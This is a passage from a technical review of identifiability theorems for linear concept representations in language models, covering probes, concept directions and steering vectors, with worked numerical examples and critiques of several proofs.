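Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the total variation condition is hard to verify rigorously, and suggest that a more general condition might replace it. They do not discuss how the coverage condition affects the predictions, but they report two checks on real models, both using word pairs for Park and colleagues' 27 concepts.

In one check, Liu and colleagues used the accuracy of linear probes as a proxy for the size of the remainder, reasoning that a large remainder would make the concepts harder to classify. They trained probes on Pythia models with between one and twelve billion parameters, using 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The probes were highly accurate for most of the concepts across three random splits, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the remainder is small in practice.

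But a probe can be accurate even when the remainder is large. In the 90% source, if the plural has probability 0.999, the remainder is 3.34, which is larger than the token log-odds of 2.19. The token log-odds are still positive whenever the plural is more likely than the singular, so a probe with its threshold at zero classifies every prompt as well as the exact posterior would. Probe accuracy depends on whether the two groups' embeddings lie on different sides of a boundary, and is largely unaffected by how their distance from it grows.

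The other check tries to measure ε and the total variation distance. Liu and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 27 concepts and rescaled the vector of predicted probabilities to sum to one. They treat the result as a rough substitute for the posterior. The distances from one concept, which stands in for the reference token, to the other 26 range from 0.075 to 0.294. Multiplying each distance by |log ε| gives at most 0.086, which they interpret as evidence that the remainder is negligible.

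The products are small mainly because the estimate of ε is large, at 0.7473, which makes |log ε| only 0.29. Even this estimate is favourable, since it is the fifth percentile of the values across the examples. In most examples, the leading concept had no more than about a quarter of the total. If ε were 0.001, as the first assumption would suggest, the same distances would give products of roughly 0.5 to 2.

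The substitute is also a poor match for the theorem. It treats 27 separate concepts as competing values of one variable, although a word can be both French and plural. A low share for the leading concept therefore does not show that the text leaves the concepts uncertain. The numbers provide little support for the assumptions, though they do not refute them.

### Certainty from the context alone

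*Concept Component Analysis* replaces ε with the entropy of the concepts given the context:

H(c|x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) log p(c|x).

The entropy is zero when one configuration has probability 1, and the theorem requires it to approach zero. This is stricter than the earlier assumption because the context alone has to settle the concepts. In the first example of "The sheep", where "are" followed only plural subjects, the plural had a probability of two thirds given the prompt alone, which is an entropy of 0.92 bits. Once "are" followed, the plural was certain. That prompt satisfies the 2025 assumption when "are" comes next, but not the 2026 one.

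In return, the formula claimed in the 2026 theorem is more useful. It expresses the embedding as a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of separate concepts. The proof first shows that, as the entropy vanishes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the product of the individual concepts' probabilities approaches zero. It then takes logarithms and replaces the log-probability of each configuration with a sum of one term per concept.

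The second step does not follow, because the divergence gives little weight to improbable configurations, while their log-probabilities can be very large in magnitude. Suppose a text is English and formal with probability 0.98, French and informal with probability 0.018, and each of the other two combinations with probability 0.001. French and informality each have probability 0.019, so their product is 0.00036, a fiftieth of the true 0.018. The divergence is only 0.08, but the formula would use a log-probability of −7.93 instead of −4.02. If we make the English formal combination more certain and shrink the others in proportion, the divergence approaches zero while the error in the log-probability grows. Concepts that are exactly independent given the context avoid this problem, but near-certainty does not make them independent in the sense the formula needs.

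To remove the remainder, the paper keeps a total variation condition, with a rate based on the entropy, and drops the coverage condition. A lemma then shows that

Σ_c [p(c|yj) − p(c|y0)] log p(c|x)

approaches zero. The proof of the theorem cites this lemma as the reason that the remainder vanishes. But the remainder contains log p(c|x, y), whereas the expression in the lemma contains log p(c|x) and is exactly the linear term. The lemma therefore shows that the part of the formula the theorem keeps becomes negligible before we invert D. This is the same difficulty as in the 51% source.

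The paper also measures the entropy of probes' predictions for the 27 concepts in three Pythia models. It was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits for the 70-million-parameter model and mostly below 0.15 bits for the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. An entropy of 0.15 bits means the more likely value has a probability of about 98%. These results are encouraging, but most concepts had only 50 word pairs, and 70% of the words were used for training. A classifier with thousands of inputs and about 70 training examples can easily be overconfident.

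The theorem also requires certainty about all the concepts together. If 27 independent binary concepts each had an entropy of 0.1 bits, the most probable value of each would have a probability of about 98.7%, but the most probable configuration of all 27 would have a probability of only 0.987²⁷, or about 70%. A full description of a text would presumably involve many more than 27 concepts.

### One embedding per configuration

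If the context almost determines the concepts, a simpler result holds without the total variation or coverage conditions. Let c\* now be the most probable configuration given the prompt alone, and let η = 1 − p(c\*|x) be the probability that it is wrong. Since p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x), the probability of any next token differs from p(y|c\*) by at most η. When η is small, the prediction depends almost entirely on c\*, so the prompt's exact wording hardly matters.

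To turn this into a statement about embeddings, we need η to be small compared with p(y|c\*) for each of the tokens that make up D. The token log-odds are then close to those for c\*, and inverting D gives

f(x) ≈ v(c\*), where v(c) = (Dᵀ)⁻¹ u(c),

and u(c) is the vector of log-odds log p(yj|c) − log p(y0|c). All prompts that clearly indicate the same configuration therefore have nearly the same embedding. In the 90% source there are two such points, at 2.20/D for the plural and −2.20/D for the singular.

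If the context leaves a little doubt about the concepts, the embedding lies slightly away from the point it would occupy with no doubt. When the singular has a probability of 0.01, the token log-odds are 0.086 below their limit, and at a probability of 0.001 they are 0.009 below. Reducing the doubt tenfold therefore shrinks the shift about tenfold. Close to each such point, the embedding is approximately linear in the posterior probabilities, not in the log-posteriors.

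If a configuration makes some token impossible, that token's log-odds have no finite limit, and the embedding keeps moving outward as the context becomes more certain. If a token is very rare, the embedding also moves outward over a long stretch before it settles, as it does for the 99.99% source in the table. How much certainty is enough therefore depends partly on the tokens used to build D.

A linear probe can read the concepts from these points if the points are *affinely independent*, meaning that the differences between one point and each of the others are linearly independent. The three corners of a triangle are affinely independent, as are the four corners of a tetrahedron. We can then assign any number to each point and find weights w and a constant β such that w·v(c) + β equals the assigned number at every point. To build a probe for language, for example, we assign 0 to every English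 configuration and 1 to every French one. We can build a probe for any other concept the same way, and small shifts around the points do not change its answers.

This guarantee applies to any grouping of the configurations. If two languages and two grammatical numbers give four affinely independent points, a linear probe could separate English from French, but it could also separate English singular and French plural texts from the other two kinds. Reading language from such an arrangement with a probe would therefore not show that the model represents language as a more natural category than this mixed one.

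Affine independence is sufficient but not necessary for a category to be linearly readable. If language and number each add a fixed vector to the log-odds, the four points form a parallelogram, which lies in a plane, so they are not affinely independent. A line can still separate English from French or singular from plural, but no line separates English singular and French plural from English plural and French singular, so the mixed category is no longer readable. Structured arrangements like this also need fewer dimensions than K affinely independent points, which need at least K − 1.

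### What the simulations test

Liu and colleagues also tested their theory on artificial data. They generated binary concepts from random directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows run from each concept to those it influences. They drew each concept's probability of being 1, given the concepts that influence it, uniformly from between 0.2 and 0.8.

To produce the observed data, they gave each configuration its own position in a list, shuffled the list at random, and wrote each new position in binary. With three concepts there are eight configurations, so each shuffle gives three observed bits. Eight shuffles gave a pool of 24 bits. To imitate next-token prediction, they hid one observed bit and trained a network with three layers of 256 units to predict it from the others. They then trained logistic regression on the network's features to classify the concepts' values. They repeated each setting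 with five random seeds.

The first experiment used three concepts connected in a chain. Classification accuracy rose as the number of observed bits increased and the observations determined the concepts more completely. The second experiment varied the number of concepts from four to eight and used graphs with an average of one, two or three arrows per concept, adjusting the number of observed bits to keep the concepts nearly determined. The reported accuracy was consistent across the graphs.

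The results support the claim that linear classifiers can read concepts from the features when the observations nearly determine the concepts. They do not test whether the features are linear in the log-posteriors. Such a test was possible, since the probabilities were known and three concepts have only eight configurations, but it would have needed noisier data. Each observed bit is a fixed function of the concepts, so once the bits determine the configuration, all the others have probability zero and their log-posteriors are negative infinity.

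The first experiment is an easy test even of linear readability. For any given hidden bit, the eight configurations can produce at most eight different inputs. An untrained network with 256 features would probably map these to affinely independent points, which a linear classifier can separate however we label them. Accuracy could therefore rise with the number of observed bits just because the inputs contain more information. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much next-token training contributes.

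The later simulation in *Concept Component Analysis* is a harder test in this respect. It uses five binary concepts and a ten-dimensional representation, so the points for its 32 configurations cannot be affinely independent, and a linear classifier generally cannot separate an arbitrary grouping of them from the rest. The linear classifiers' success on the five actual concepts is therefore better evidence that the network arranged the points in a useful way.

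## Other assumptions under which predictions fix the latent variables

The formula that expresses the embedding as a linear function of the log-posteriors assumes discrete concepts and is exact only in special cases. Other theorems start from different assumptions about the source, and several need no approximation. Most of their proofs compare log-probabilities so that the unknown nonlinear terms cancel, as in the proof about two models with equal predictions.

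### A second variable that shifts the latents

Nonlinear ICA, as we saw, relies on a second observed variable u. Suppose that m continuous latents, z = (z1, ..., zm), produce an observation x = h(z), where h is smooth and invertible but otherwise arbitrary. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the latents are independent given u and that each follows an exponential family:

p(z|u) = Π_i [Q_i(z_i) / Z_i(u)] exp(Σ_j T_ij(z_i) λ_ij(u)), with j running from 1 to k.

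The functions T_ij, called sufficient statistics, do not depend on u, but the parameters λ_ij(u) do. For the earlier bell curve with k = 2, the statistics are z_i and z_i². If only the mean changes, the single statistic z_i is enough.

Now compare the density of x at some value of u with its density at a reference value u0. Passing from z to x multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, as do the functions Q_i. What remains is

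log p(x|u) − log p(x|u0) = T(z)·(λ(u) − λ(u0)) − [log Z(u) − log Z(u0)],

where T(z) and λ(u) list all km statistics and parameters, and Z(u) is the product of the Z_i(u). This is the log-odds equation again, up to a constant for each u, with T(z) as the embedding and λ(u) as the unembedding. If u meets the sufficient variability condition described earlier, so that km + 1 of its values give km linearly independent differences λ(u) − λ(u0), we can solve for T(z). A second model with the same densities must then satisfy

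T(z) = A T′(z′) + b

for some matrix A and vector b. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that A is invertible under mild conditions on the statistics, and extend the result to observations with added noise.

For example, take two latents with variance 1, whose means are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) at three values of u. The two log-density ratios are 2z1 − 2 and z2 − 0.5, so an observation with ratios of 0 and 2.5 must come from z = (1, 3). This calculation uses the unobserved means. In a second model, the latents and their means can be rotated by 45 degrees, which moves the same observation to about (2.83, 1.41) and leaves every density unchanged. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for Gaussian latents if u changes only their means.

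If u also changes the variances, the ambiguity usually disappears. With k of at least 2 and some extra smoothness, their theorem shows that each latent can be recovered individually, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one. If only the variances change, it shows the same for the squares of the latents.

Hyvärinen and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that the latents can be recovered one by one without assuming an exponential family. For each latent, they take the first and second derivatives of its log-density, which gives 2m numbers at each u. They require 2m + 1 values of u at which the differences from the reference are linearly independent. This condition fails when k = 1, because changing u then multiplies both derivatives of a latent's term by the same factor, so the differences span at most m dimensions instead of 2m.

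Simulations support the theory when its assumptions hold. Khemakhem and colleagues generated five latents whose distributions changed across 40 segments of a time series, then mixed them with a neural network. Their method used the segment as u, and the latents it recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary variational autoencoder, which does not use u, failed to recover them, as did two variants designed to separate latents.

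Another of their simulations shows that a model can predict well without recovering the latent variables. Time-contrastive learning, an earlier method, trains a classifier to identify the segment that an observation came from. When one coordinate of the observation was enough to identify the segment, the classifier became accurate without separating the latents. The theory requires the classifier to output the exact probability of each segment, but a classifier can choose the right segment almost every time while getting the small probabilities wrong.

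Text does not fit these assumptions well. The theorem covers continuous observations. Khemakhem and colleagues extended it to discrete ones in the published version of their paper, but later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. The latents must also be independent given u, and Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that u therefore cannot be just any function of x. If u were z1 + z2, for instance, z1 and u together would determine z2. Using the next token as u creates a similar problem, because conditioning on a token that depends on several latents generally makes them dependent on one another.

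However, the derivation of A above does not use independence. The cancellation works for any function Q(z) that does not change with u, even one that makes the latents dependent on each other. Independence matters only for later separating the latents from their linear mixture.

### Classes clustered around directions

A classifier's labels can play the part of u. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that the latent vector z lies on the unit sphere in d dimensions and that each class y has a direction v_y on that sphere. The latents of a class cluster around its direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the sphere:

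p(z|y) ∝ exp(κ v_y·z).

A larger κ gives tighter clusters. An injective function then maps z to the observation x. A network learns to predict y from x by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which next-token training also uses.

The normalising constant of this distribution is the same for every class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule therefore gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y0|x) = κ z·(v_y − v_y0).

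The source is therefore itself a softmax model, with κz as its embedding and the class directions as its unembeddings. A perfect classifier makes the same predictions as the source, so the earlier theorem about two models applies to them. If the differences between class directions span all d dimensions, the classifier's embedding must be an invertible matrix times z. This result identifies the true latents, and not just another model's embedding, only because of the assumption that the source has the softmax form.

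Suppose that κ = 2 and that three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For an input with z = (0.6, 0.8), the log-odds relative to the first class are 2(z2 − z1) = 0.4 for the second class and −4z1 = −2.4 for the third. The value for the third class gives z1 = 0.6, and the value for the second then gives z2 = 0.8. The exact class probabilities therefore determine where a point lies within its cluster, which a class label alone would not.

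Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with 100 classes and 1,000 samples. They measured how much of the variance in the true latents a linear map from the learned embedding could explain:

| Distribution around each class direction | Latent dimensions | κ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Mises–Fisher | 5 | 10 | 99.8% |
| von Mises–Fisher | 10 | 10 | 97.2% |
| von Mises–Fisher | 20 | 10 | 82.1% |
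| von Mises–Fisher | 5 | 50 | 65.5% |
| Normal | 5 | – | 99.6% |
| Laplace | 5 | – | 85.4% |

The first four rows satisfy the theorem's assumptions and the last two violate them, yet the worst result is in the fourth row. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that samples of the same class overlap too much when κ is high. Another likely reason is that tight clusters make most class probabilities extremely small. The position of z then affects the loss only through differences among tiny probabilities, and training does little to make these accurate. The theorem assumes that all log-odds are exact, so it doesn't account for this problem.

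They also trained networks to classify objects in standard image datasets, then tried to predict other properties from the embeddings. In the Shapes 3D dataset, a linear map predicted an object's horizontal angle with a correlation of 0.04 from raw pixels and 0.93 from a convolutional network's embedding. In dSprites, which shows simple shapes at various positions, the correlation for horizontal position was 0.92 from raw pixels and 0.99 from the embedding.

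The theorem does not explain the dSprites result. Every shape appears at every position and the image makes the shape clear, so the ideal class probabilities do not depend on position. With three shapes, the predictions constrain at most two of the embedding's 512 dimensions. The other dimensions must encode position because of the architecture or the way the network learns. On ImageNet photographs, most of the properties that human annotators labelled were also linearly readable from trained classifiers, but some, such as brightness, were readable from untrained ones too.

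### Binary concepts and parallel differences

Concepts are again discrete in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), where all of them are binary. Each configuration of concepts produces its own token, so a token reveals the value of every concept. A prompt determines some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". Requiring one token per configuration is restrictive because each added concept doubles the number of tokens needed.

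Their first theorem concerns pairs of tokens that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Suppose that after every prompt that leaves gender open, the log-odds within each pair equal the overall log-odds of female against male. This holds, for instance, if the concepts are independent. Then for all these prompts,

f(x)·(g("queen") − g("king")) = f(x)·(g("woman") − g("man")).

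If two vectors have the same inner product with each of these embeddings, they have the same projection onto the embeddings' span. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the projected differences are parallel, which would help to explain why the analogy "king is to queen as man is to woman" holds in so many models.

The theorem covers only the projected part of each difference vector. If 40% of the people in the texts are female, the inner product is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 after every prompt that leaves gender open, so the projected difference has the same effect after all of them and carries no information about the prompt. If the genders are equally common, the inner product and the projected difference are both zero, so the projected difference has no direction. The model might use the part that the projection removes to distinguish prompts such as "She is a" from "He is a", but the theorem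 does not require that part to be parallel across pairs.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that matching log-odds are a strong requirement, and argue that training can produce parallel differences between unembeddings without them. Their second theorem concerns prompts that determine the concept's value, so that one token of each pair should have probability zero. A softmax probability can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings. For a simplified loss with fixed embeddings, they prove that the differences for all pairs converge to the same direction.

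A case with two coordinates shows the mechanism. Let the embedding be (1, 1) for prompts that settle the gender as female and (−1, 1) for those that settle it as male, and write a pair's unembedding difference as (a, b). The simplified loss for each pair is

exp(−a − b) + exp(−a + b) = 2 exp(−a) cosh(b).

The loss always falls as a increases, and for any a it is lowest at b = 0. Suppose the difference for one pair starts at (0, 1) and the difference for another starts at (0, −1). With very small training steps, sinh(b) shrinks in proportion to exp(−a). When a reaches 3, b is about 0.06 for the first pair and −0.06 for the second, and the two differences are about two degrees apart.

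This argument depends on probabilities of exactly zero. If the correct token of one pair has a 99% share after both kinds of prompt, its log-odds are 4.6 and −4.6, and the best difference is (4.6, 0). If another pair has a 99% share after female prompts but only 90% after male ones, its log-odds are 4.6 and −2.2, and the best difference is (3.4, 1.2). Training then has a finite target for each pair, and the directions of these two targets differ by 19 degrees. In real text, a word's probability is rarely exactly zero, so the theorem describes a tendency in training that the text's word frequencies can counteract. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, however, linear representations emerged even with randomly chosen probabilities and dependencies among the concepts.

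They also prove a version in which gradient descent trains the embeddings too. If all the vectors start at right angles and with equal length, the difference between the male and female embeddings ends up parallel to the unembedding differences. This alignment comes from the starting vectors and the training method, since models with equal predictions can differ in the angle between the embedding and unembedding differences.

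### Concepts as linear constraints

Most applications don't need to recover every latent behind a text or photograph. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only a chosen set of concepts. They again assume that x = h(z) with continuous latents, but make no assumption about how the latents are distributed or depend on each other. The simplest concept is a direction a in the latent space, and its value for an observation is the inner product a·z. If the concept is redness, all images with the same degree of redness b satisfy a·z = b. More complex concepts combine several such constraints into Az = b, where A is a matrix with one row per direction.

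The data consist of a base collection and further collections filtered by concept, such as photographs of dark red objects. Because people filter imprecisely, the constraint holds only up to noise with a symmetric density q. The density of the latents in a filtered collection is then

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) q(b − a·z).

Comparing a filtered collection with the base one cancels both p(z) and the effect of h, which leaves log q(b − a·z) plus a constant. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, one collection filtered at b = 1 and another at b = 0 have a log-density ratio of

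−(1 − a·z)²/2 + (a·z)²/2 = a·z − ½,

up to a constant. The ratio therefore reveals the concept's value for every image, even though h could be highly nonlinear.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, n + 2 collections are enough to identify n such one-dimensional concepts. Earlier theorems typically required about as many collections as there are latent dimensions. Five collections could be enough for three concepts in a thousand-dimensional latent space. In general, the method recovers each concept's value up to scaling and a shift. It recovers nothing outside the span of the chosen directions, because no collection varies there in a known way. If the collections vary only redness and size, two models that fit them perfectly could represent the background in unrelated ways.

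Next-token training does not sort its text into collections of this kind. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume, based on earlier experiments, that the model already represents truthfulness linearly, so their results there do not test whether prediction alone would have produced this representation.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places many of the auxiliary-variable theorems in one framework, in which an observed attribute a changes the distribution of the latent concepts c. The central quantity is the log-density ratio log p(c|a) − log p(c|a0), called the attribute potential. It also determines when two models that agree on the observed attributes must agree on new ones. For example, suppose that in every candidate model the potential of formal French text is the sum of the potentials of formal text and French text. Two models that agree on the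 base text, formal text and French text must then agree on formal French text. Without this additivity, they could disagree on it.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study layers of discrete latents that select the steps in a chain of reasoning in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. If each latent state has a distinct observable effect, among other conditions, the distribution of reasoning texts determines the latents and their connections, up to the names of the states. But if each problem comes with only one standard solution, steps that always occur together cannot be separated. The result does not show where or in what form a network represents the steps.

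### Natural latents

All of these approaches assume a particular form for the distribution of the latents or the predictions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, assume neither a softmax nor an exponential family. They consider two agents, such as a person and an AI system, that make the same predictions about observable data but explain them with different latents, and ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's.

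Some assumptions concern how each latent relates to two separate parts of the data, X1 and X2. A latent is *redundant* if either part alone determines it. For example, either half of a document usually reveals its language. A latent is a *mediator* if the two parts are independent given its value, so it accounts for all the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator determines any redundant latent.

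The approximate version measures uncertainty with entropy, H, and shared information with mutual information, I. The conditional mutual information I(X1; X2|V) is the average amount by which learning X2 reduces the entropy of X1 when V is already known. Suppose that a discrete latent U has entropy at most ε given either part, and that a latent V leaves the parts with at most δ of mutual information. Then

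H(U|V) ≤ δ + 2ε.

To prove this, first split the uncertainty about U into what remains after seeing X1 and what X1 removes:

H(U|V) = H(U|X1, V) + I(U; X1|V).

The first term is at most H(U|X1), which is at most ε. For the second term, adding X2 to U can only increase the information about X1, so

I(U; X1|V) ≤ I(X1; X2|V) + I(X1; U|X2, V) ≤ δ + H(U|X2) ≤ δ + ε.

Adding the two bounds gives the result. Wentworth and Lorell state the same bound with different symbols and prove it with diagrams. They measure the failure of mediation with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the mutual information when there are two parts. The proof also shows that the two redundancy errors can be counted separately, as δ + H(U|X1) + H(U|X2).

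Their numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is a perfect mediator and δ = 0. The majority result of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same one. The exceptions occur when the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines this majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own majority exactly, counting the two batches' errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

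Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it is both redundant and a mediator. A natural latent is a function of every other mediator, so if one agent uses a natural latent, it is a function of the other agent's latent as long as that latent is also a mediator. If both agents use natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other. No weaker condition would guarantee that an agent's latent is a function of whichever mediator the other agent uses. The other agent could use X1 as its latent, because X1 is a mediator: once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about it. The same is true of X2. A latent that is a function of every mediator must therefore be a function of each part alone, as redundancy requires.

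The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example of a natural latent, because it can be determined from any sizeable region, and the detailed states of two distant regions are nearly independent once it is known. But many distributions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell's bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two parts, the first 500 and the second 500.

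The language of a document is redundant but not natural, since the two halves also share a topic, names and a style. The inequality still applies, with language as U and some richer latent as V. Suppose that English and French are equally common and that either half makes the language 99.9% certain, which leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty. If the halves have 0.02 bits of mutual information given V, then V determines the language to within 0.043 bits, and the best guess from V is wrong at most about 2% of the time. This requirement on V is demanding, because if V omitted only whether the main character is called Anna or Maria, and both halves used the name, δ could be a full bit. The bound would then be useless, since the language has only one bit of entropy.

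If the two parts are the prompt and the next token, a language model's final embedding f(x) meets the mediation condition exactly (δ = 0), because under the model's own distribution the prompt affects the next token only through f(x). Any variable that is evident both from the prompt and from the next token must then be nearly a function of the embedding. Requiring the variable to be evident from the next token excludes many variables, since few tokens reveal a text's sentiment or topic. Even for grammatical number, the bound on the uncertainty that remains given the embedding can be loose. In the earlier source where the verb matches the subject 90% of the time, the verb alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about number. If every prompt makes the number 99% certain, the prompt leaves 0.08 bits, so the bound is 0.55 bits. The true uncertainty given the embedding is only 0.08 bits, because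 in that source the embedding determines the posterior.

A longer continuation would reveal more concepts, but the final embedding at one position need not mediate between a prompt and everything that follows, because later positions in a transformer can also draw on stored vectors from earlier layers. All of these vectors together do mediate, but so does the prompt itself. Applied to the prompt, the same reasoning shows only that properties such as a document's language are functions of its text, which is unsurprising.

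The theorem also doesn't restrict the form of the function from V to U. Suppose X1 and X2 are both copies of a number drawn at random from 0, 1, 2 and 3. If V is the number and U is whether it is odd, then V is a mediator, U is redundant, and V determines U exactly. But U alternates as V increases, so no single threshold on V separates odd from even, and a linear probe on V would fail.

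## What the theorems license for concept directions, probes and steering

Researchers who look for a concept inside a language model mostly subtract the vectors of texts that differ in the concept, train a linear probe to detect it, or add a steering vector to change it in the output. All three methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes as a family of claims. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists separately the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept and the claim that all counterfactual pairs for the concept (pairs of texts that differ only in that concept) share a subspace.

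### Three tools from one matrix

Liu and colleagues derive all three tools from the mixing matrix A in their approximate formula f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b, where ℓ(x) lists the log-posteriors of the configurations. The remainder that this formula drops can be large, as we saw, but suppose that it is negligible. Suppose also that the concepts are binary and independent given the prompt, and write λ_k(x) for the log-odds of concept k. Each row of A sums to zero, so only the log-odds affect the embedding, and the formula becomes

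f(x) ≈ Σ_k λ_k(x) a_k + constant.

The vector a_k is half the difference between the sum of the columns of A for configurations in which concept k is present and the sum of the remaining columns.

For example, let a be (1, 1) for number and (0, 2) for language, with a constant of zero. An English prompt with log-odds of −3 for French and −3 for the plural has the embedding (−3, −9). If the log-odds of the plural rise to 3, the embedding becomes (3, −3). The difference is (6, 6), or six times the number vector, and it would be the same for a French prompt. Adding (6, 6) to the embedding of any prompt therefore raises the log-odds of the plural by 6 and doesn't change the log-odds of French. A probe for number needs weights w whose inner product with (1, 1) is 1 and with (0, 2) is 0, so w = (1, 0). Applied to (3, −3), it gives the correct log-odds of 3.

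Such a probe exists only if the vector for its concept is not a combination of the other concepts' vectors. Liu and colleagues' general condition for a probe is W A_k ≈ I, where A_k has one column for each value of concept k. No W can satisfy this exactly, because the columns of A_k sum to zero. Their version for binary concepts avoids this problem by using the difference between the two columns. Both versions omit the requirement that the probe be unaffected by the other concepts.

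Liu and colleagues do not assume that the concepts are independent given the prompt. They argue that when the context makes every concept nearly certain, two prompts that differ in one concept have nearly the same probabilities for the others. The logarithms of those probabilities can still differ substantially. Suppose that replacing "dog" with "dogs" raises the probability of the plural from 1% to 99% and that of French from 0.1% to 1%. The text is almost certainly English in both cases, but the log-odds of French rise by 2.31, compared with 9.19 for the plural. The difference between the embeddings therefore has a substantial language component as well.

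Jiang and colleagues prove a related result without using log-posteriors. In their model, each configuration has its own token, and a prompt that determines one of two unrelated concepts gives no information about the other. The log-odds between two tokens that differ only in the other concept therefore stay the same, so the change in the embedding is orthogonal to the difference between those tokens' unembeddings. If this kind of orthogonality holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same predictions, because the inner product of an embedding change and an unembedding difference is a change in log-odds.

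### When differences are parallel

A source with four tokens, "dog", "dogs", "chien" and "chiens", shows when a concept has a single direction. In this example, the context determines the language and the number, so each configuration has one embedding. In a source with *independent errors*, the next token expresses each concept correctly 90% of the time. After an English singular context, "dog" has probability 0.81, "dogs" and "chien" have 0.09 each, and "chiens" has 0.01. In a source with *equal errors*, the right token has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. The table gives the log-odds of "dogs", "chien" and "chiens" against "dog".

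| Context | Independent errors | Equal errors |
|---|---|---|
| English singular | (−2.20, −2.20, −4.39) | (−4.57, −4.57, −4.57) |
| English plural | (2.20, −2.20, 0) | (4.57, 0, 0) |
| French singular | (−2.20, 2.20, 0) | (0, 4.57, 0) |
| French plural | (2.20, 2.20, 4.39) | (0, 0, 4.57) |

With independent errors, the log-odds change by (4.39, 0, 4.39) from singular to plural in both languages. With equal errors, they change by (9.15, 4.57, 4.57) in English and (0, −4.57, 4.57) in French, and these two vectors are not parallel. An invertible matrix maps these changes to changes in the embeddings and preserves whether they are parallel. Every model with three coordinates that makes these predictions and satisfies the diversity condition therefore has one direction for grammatical number when the source has independent errors and two when it has equal errors.

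The difference comes from how the concepts combine. With independent errors, the log-probability of a token is the sum of one term for language and one for number, so changing the number has the same effect in either language. With equal errors, the log-probability can't be written as such a sum. Language and number can be causally separable in both sources, so separability alone does not make the differences parallel. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead links approximately parallel differences to whether a concept has a linear representation.

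A linear probe separates singular from plural contexts whether the errors are independent or equal. With weights (1, −1, 1) on the three log-odds, its output is −4.39 for singular contexts and 4.39 for plural ones when the errors are independent, and −4.57 and 4.57 when they are equal. An accurate probe is therefore not evidence that a concept has a single direction.

Steering depends more on the errors being independent. If they are, adding the English singular-to-plural step to the French singular context gives exactly the French plural context. With equal errors, the same operation gives log-odds of (9.15, 9.15, 4.57), so "dogs" and "chien" each have a probability of about 50%, and the intended "chiens" has 0.5%.

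Researchers usually average the differences over many pairs, but this only partly helps. With equal errors, the average of the English and French steps is (4.57, 0, 4.57). Adding it to the French singular context moves the probe's score from −4.57 to 4.57, the score of a plural context. But "dogs", "chien" and "chiens" are now equally likely, so the next word is singular a third of the time and English another third of the time. So a steering vector can have the intended effect on a probe's score without having it on the text.

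Liu and colleagues' result for concept directions requires the context to become more certain, but in this example certainty makes the differences less parallel. Suppose, in the source with equal errors, that the context leaves independent doubts of 10% each about the language and the number. The singular-to-plural steps are then (4.20, 0.51, 3.69) in English and (3.19, −0.51, 3.69) in French, which are nearly parallel. These doubts outweigh the 1% errors in the choice of token, so the probabilities are close to those that independent errors would give. As the context becomes certain, the token errors dominate and the steps become less parallel.

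### All or none

Marconato and colleagues study linear properties without assuming any latent variables. They divide a text into a context s, a query q and a reply y. For example, s could be "All roads lead to Rome", q "What is the written language?" and y "English". A model *linearly represents* a query if there are a matrix H and a vector t, which may depend on the query, such that for every context

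f(sq) = H f(s) + t,

where sq is the context followed by the query. The full definition requires this only within a chosen subspace that contains the unembedding differences of the relevant replies. The idea of treating a relation as a matrix goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton's work in 2001, and Hernandez and colleagues (2024) later found evidence for it in the hidden layers of transformers.

This property leads to a definition of probing based on prompts. Take the query "Is the text written in English?" and let Δ be the unembedding of "yes" minus that of "no". The log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the query are

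f(sq)·Δ = f(s)·(HᵀΔ) + t·Δ.

A linear probe with weights HᵀΔ and bias t·Δ can therefore predict the model's answer from the embedding of the text before the model has processed the question. When there are several possible answers, Marconato and colleagues require a linear map followed by a softmax to reproduce the model's probabilities for those answers, rescaled to sum to one.

Under this definition, the concept is the model's own answer. If the model's answer for a Dutch text is "yes", a perfect probe must also output "yes". Ordinary probing uses human labels, so its accuracy also depends on whether the model's answers are correct.

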